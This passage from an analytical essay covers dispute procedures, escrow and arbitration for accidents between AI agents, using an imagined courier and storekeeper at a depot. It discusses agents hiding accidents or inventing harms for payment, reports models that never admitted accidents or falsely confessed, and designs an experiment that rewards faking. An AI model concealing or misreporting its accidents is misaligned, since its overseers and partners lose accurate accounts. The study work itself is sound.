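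A provisional payment has to be reversible, and many existing payments are not. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) cites a survey by Zhang and colleagues, which found no way to reverse payments in the blockchain systems already available to agents. The paper proposes escrow, which holds the money until the buyer has received the goods or a refund is due. The Agentic Commerce Protocol lets people buy through assistants such as ChatGPT. The merchant handles refunds, as OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* explains, but is often the other party to the dispute.

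Two proposed procedures cover the decision itself. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many internet standards. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) describes a process for disputed transactions between agents. An agent may flag a problem, but only the person or company it works for can file a claim. The money stays in escrow until the case ends. AI arbitrators have four hours to rule on transactions of up to $1,000, and human arbitrators have a day to rule on larger ones. Either side can appeal once.

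Stone's arbitrators can only release, refund or divide the money held for the transaction. If the courier charged $50 for a trip and broke $5,000 worth of glass, they could award the storekeeper at most $50. The draft also lists nine grounds for a claim, and none of them depends on whether a harm was accidental.

*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) would let agents file claims themselves, before human or AI judges. The accused agent can reply with a defence such as force majeure, an event outside its control. This is the closest thing to an excuse in any of these protocols, but the parties choose the rules that decide whether it succeeds. That version of the draft expired in April 2026.

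A company may not have to wait for a new standard to find a neutral third party. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* provide for both an AI and a human arbitrator in two-party disputes on its online platform.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closest to the problem at the depot. It recommends that organisations agree in advance on what key terms mean and how to resolve disputes, so that recovery can go ahead even when each side insists its own agent acted correctly. It also warns that agents can fill in the same form but mean different things by their entries. The courier might write "accident" for a crash it caused by skipping a brake check, while the storekeeper would call it negligence.

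### Would agents report their accidents?

The models in Payne's nuclear simulation never admitted an accident, and an agent at the depot could have a financial reason not to admit one either. Suppose the storekeeper discovers half of all unreported accidents. Reporting one costs the courier 3, while hiding it costs 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. To make reporting worthwhile, a hidden accident would have to cost the courier at least 6 when discovered. This higher charge should apply only if the courier knew about the harm, since it can't report a shelf that collapsed after it drove away.

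*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes another penalty, barring agents from later joint tasks if they fail to supply valid records. American aviation instead rewards reporting. A pilot who inadvertently breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an aircraft accident.

Language-model agents have also confessed to harm they didn't cause. A notice should therefore give only what the agent observed, such as "I was in bay 4 at 9:14 and the crates there are broken", and let the neutral decide who caused the damage.

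### Could a partner exploit the procedure?

A dishonest storekeeper could invent harms to collect payments of 3. Suppose the neutral checks a share *a* of claims, cancels the payment for any false claim it finds and fines the storekeeper 6. A false claim then earns 3(1 − *a*) − 6*a* on average, so lying stops being profitable once the neutral checks a third of claims.

The courier could abuse the ban on retaliation by causing one "accident" after another while the storekeeper had to keep helping. Each would cost the courier 3 and gain it only 1, so this would make sense only if the courier couldn't pay or gained something else from the harm. The ban should still end once the courier owes more than its deposit. It should also let the storekeeper protect itself, for instance by keeping the courier out of the glassware bay until somebody has checked its brakes. The companies would have to define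 such measures in advance, because an excusing courier could mistake them for retaliation.

### What if the decision comes too late?

Stone's arbitrators have four hours to rule, which is quick for a court, but an agent that could retaliate once a second could do so 14,400 times in that time. The software that connects the two agents should therefore block retaliation rather than rely on either agent to hold back.

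The companies also need to decide what happens if the neutral misses its deadline. In the April 2026 version of his draft, Stone proposed automatically refunding the buyer, which would have given a dishonest buyer a reason to overload the arbitrators. In the September version, Stone recommends keeping the money on hold and appointing new arbitrators, although a table there still lists the automatic refund.

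A late decision matters less at the depot because the storekeeper has already received its 3. The delay mainly hurts a courier that should get the money back.

### The neutral still has to choose a norm

Even with complete evidence, the neutral third party can't determine from it whether a careful courier should pay. Stone claims, without giving data, that about 40% of cases in Kleros, an online arbitration system, depend on unclear terms rather than on whether somebody did the work.

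Stone's example shows how a ruling can depend on an unstated norm. A small business tells its agent to book a hotel in Portland, and the agent books a $250 room in Maine when the business wanted Oregon. The arbitrators find the instruction ambiguous and the agent's choice reasonable. They return $175 to the business and leave the hotel's side with $75. The hotel's side apparently provided the booking that the agent requested, yet it bears 70% of the loss. Stone gives no rule that leads to this split, and other norms might lead to different ones. A strict norm might make the business pay for its own agent's mistake, while another might divide the loss equally.

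According to *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chain of responsibility among many AI agents may have no single logical end, because the agents may not share a set of basic principles. An AI arbitrator doesn't avoid this problem. Language models differ greatly in how they respond to a partner that defects, so the choice of model could decide the case.

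The companies should therefore choose the rule themselves, before either knows which agent will cause the next accident. They may still want different rules. If the courier causes ten accidents for every one the storekeeper causes, its company will prefer negligence to strict liability. But in the depot model, the courier loses 30 from ten payments and about 99 from ten spirals, so strict liability is still much better for it than no rule. The storekeeper could also offer something in return, such as lower charges for wrapping.

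The neutral party also has to be independent. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) illustrates its proposal with an invented dispute over a blocked payment, which a panel of three people resolves. One of the three works for the company that received the complaint. At the depot, a courier that lost before such a panel might see the ruling as another attack by the storekeeper.

### A test with language models

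Kang and Diponegoro cite an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a public system of rules reduced collusion between language models from 50% to 5.6%. This suggests that language models can respond to a shared set of rules, but the experiment didn't involve accidents.

Researchers could test the procedure by using language models as the players in the depot game and running the missing experiment on strict and excusing players. A computer error would stop an excusing agent from helping on the first day. Its partner would be strict in half of the games and excusing in the rest. Only the agent that failed to help would know about the error, unless the procedure revealed it.

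The researchers would assign each pair to one of four conditions: no procedure, a shared record that shows intended moves, an automatic payment of 3, or the full procedure. The record should prevent retaliation between two excusing agents but shouldn't satisfy a strict victim. The payment should satisfy a strict victim even without the record. If the payment alone worked as well as the full procedure for every pair, the neutral party would be unnecessary.

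The pairs without a procedure should get an equally long instruction that merely encourages cooperation. Otherwise the extra text alone might explain the result, since a sentence about mistakes was enough to make GPT-4 forgive a defection. The researchers would also have to check that agents in the full procedure still held their assigned norms. If a strict agent just obeyed its newest instruction, the result would show that the model follows instructions, not that the procedure can reconcile two norms. The researchers could check this by asking each agent privately, after the case closed, whether the other had wronged it.

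If spirals vary in length as the depot model predicts, the researchers would need about 115 games per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from nine retaliations to six. They should spread these games across several models and wordings.

In a second round, agents could earn extra points by faking accidents, hiding them or inventing harms. The researchers would compare total earnings with and without the procedure, after deducting the cost of checks and hearings. This round should pair models from different developers. Two companies could run it with their own agents in a shared simulation before letting them into a real depot, like the joint exercises that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends.
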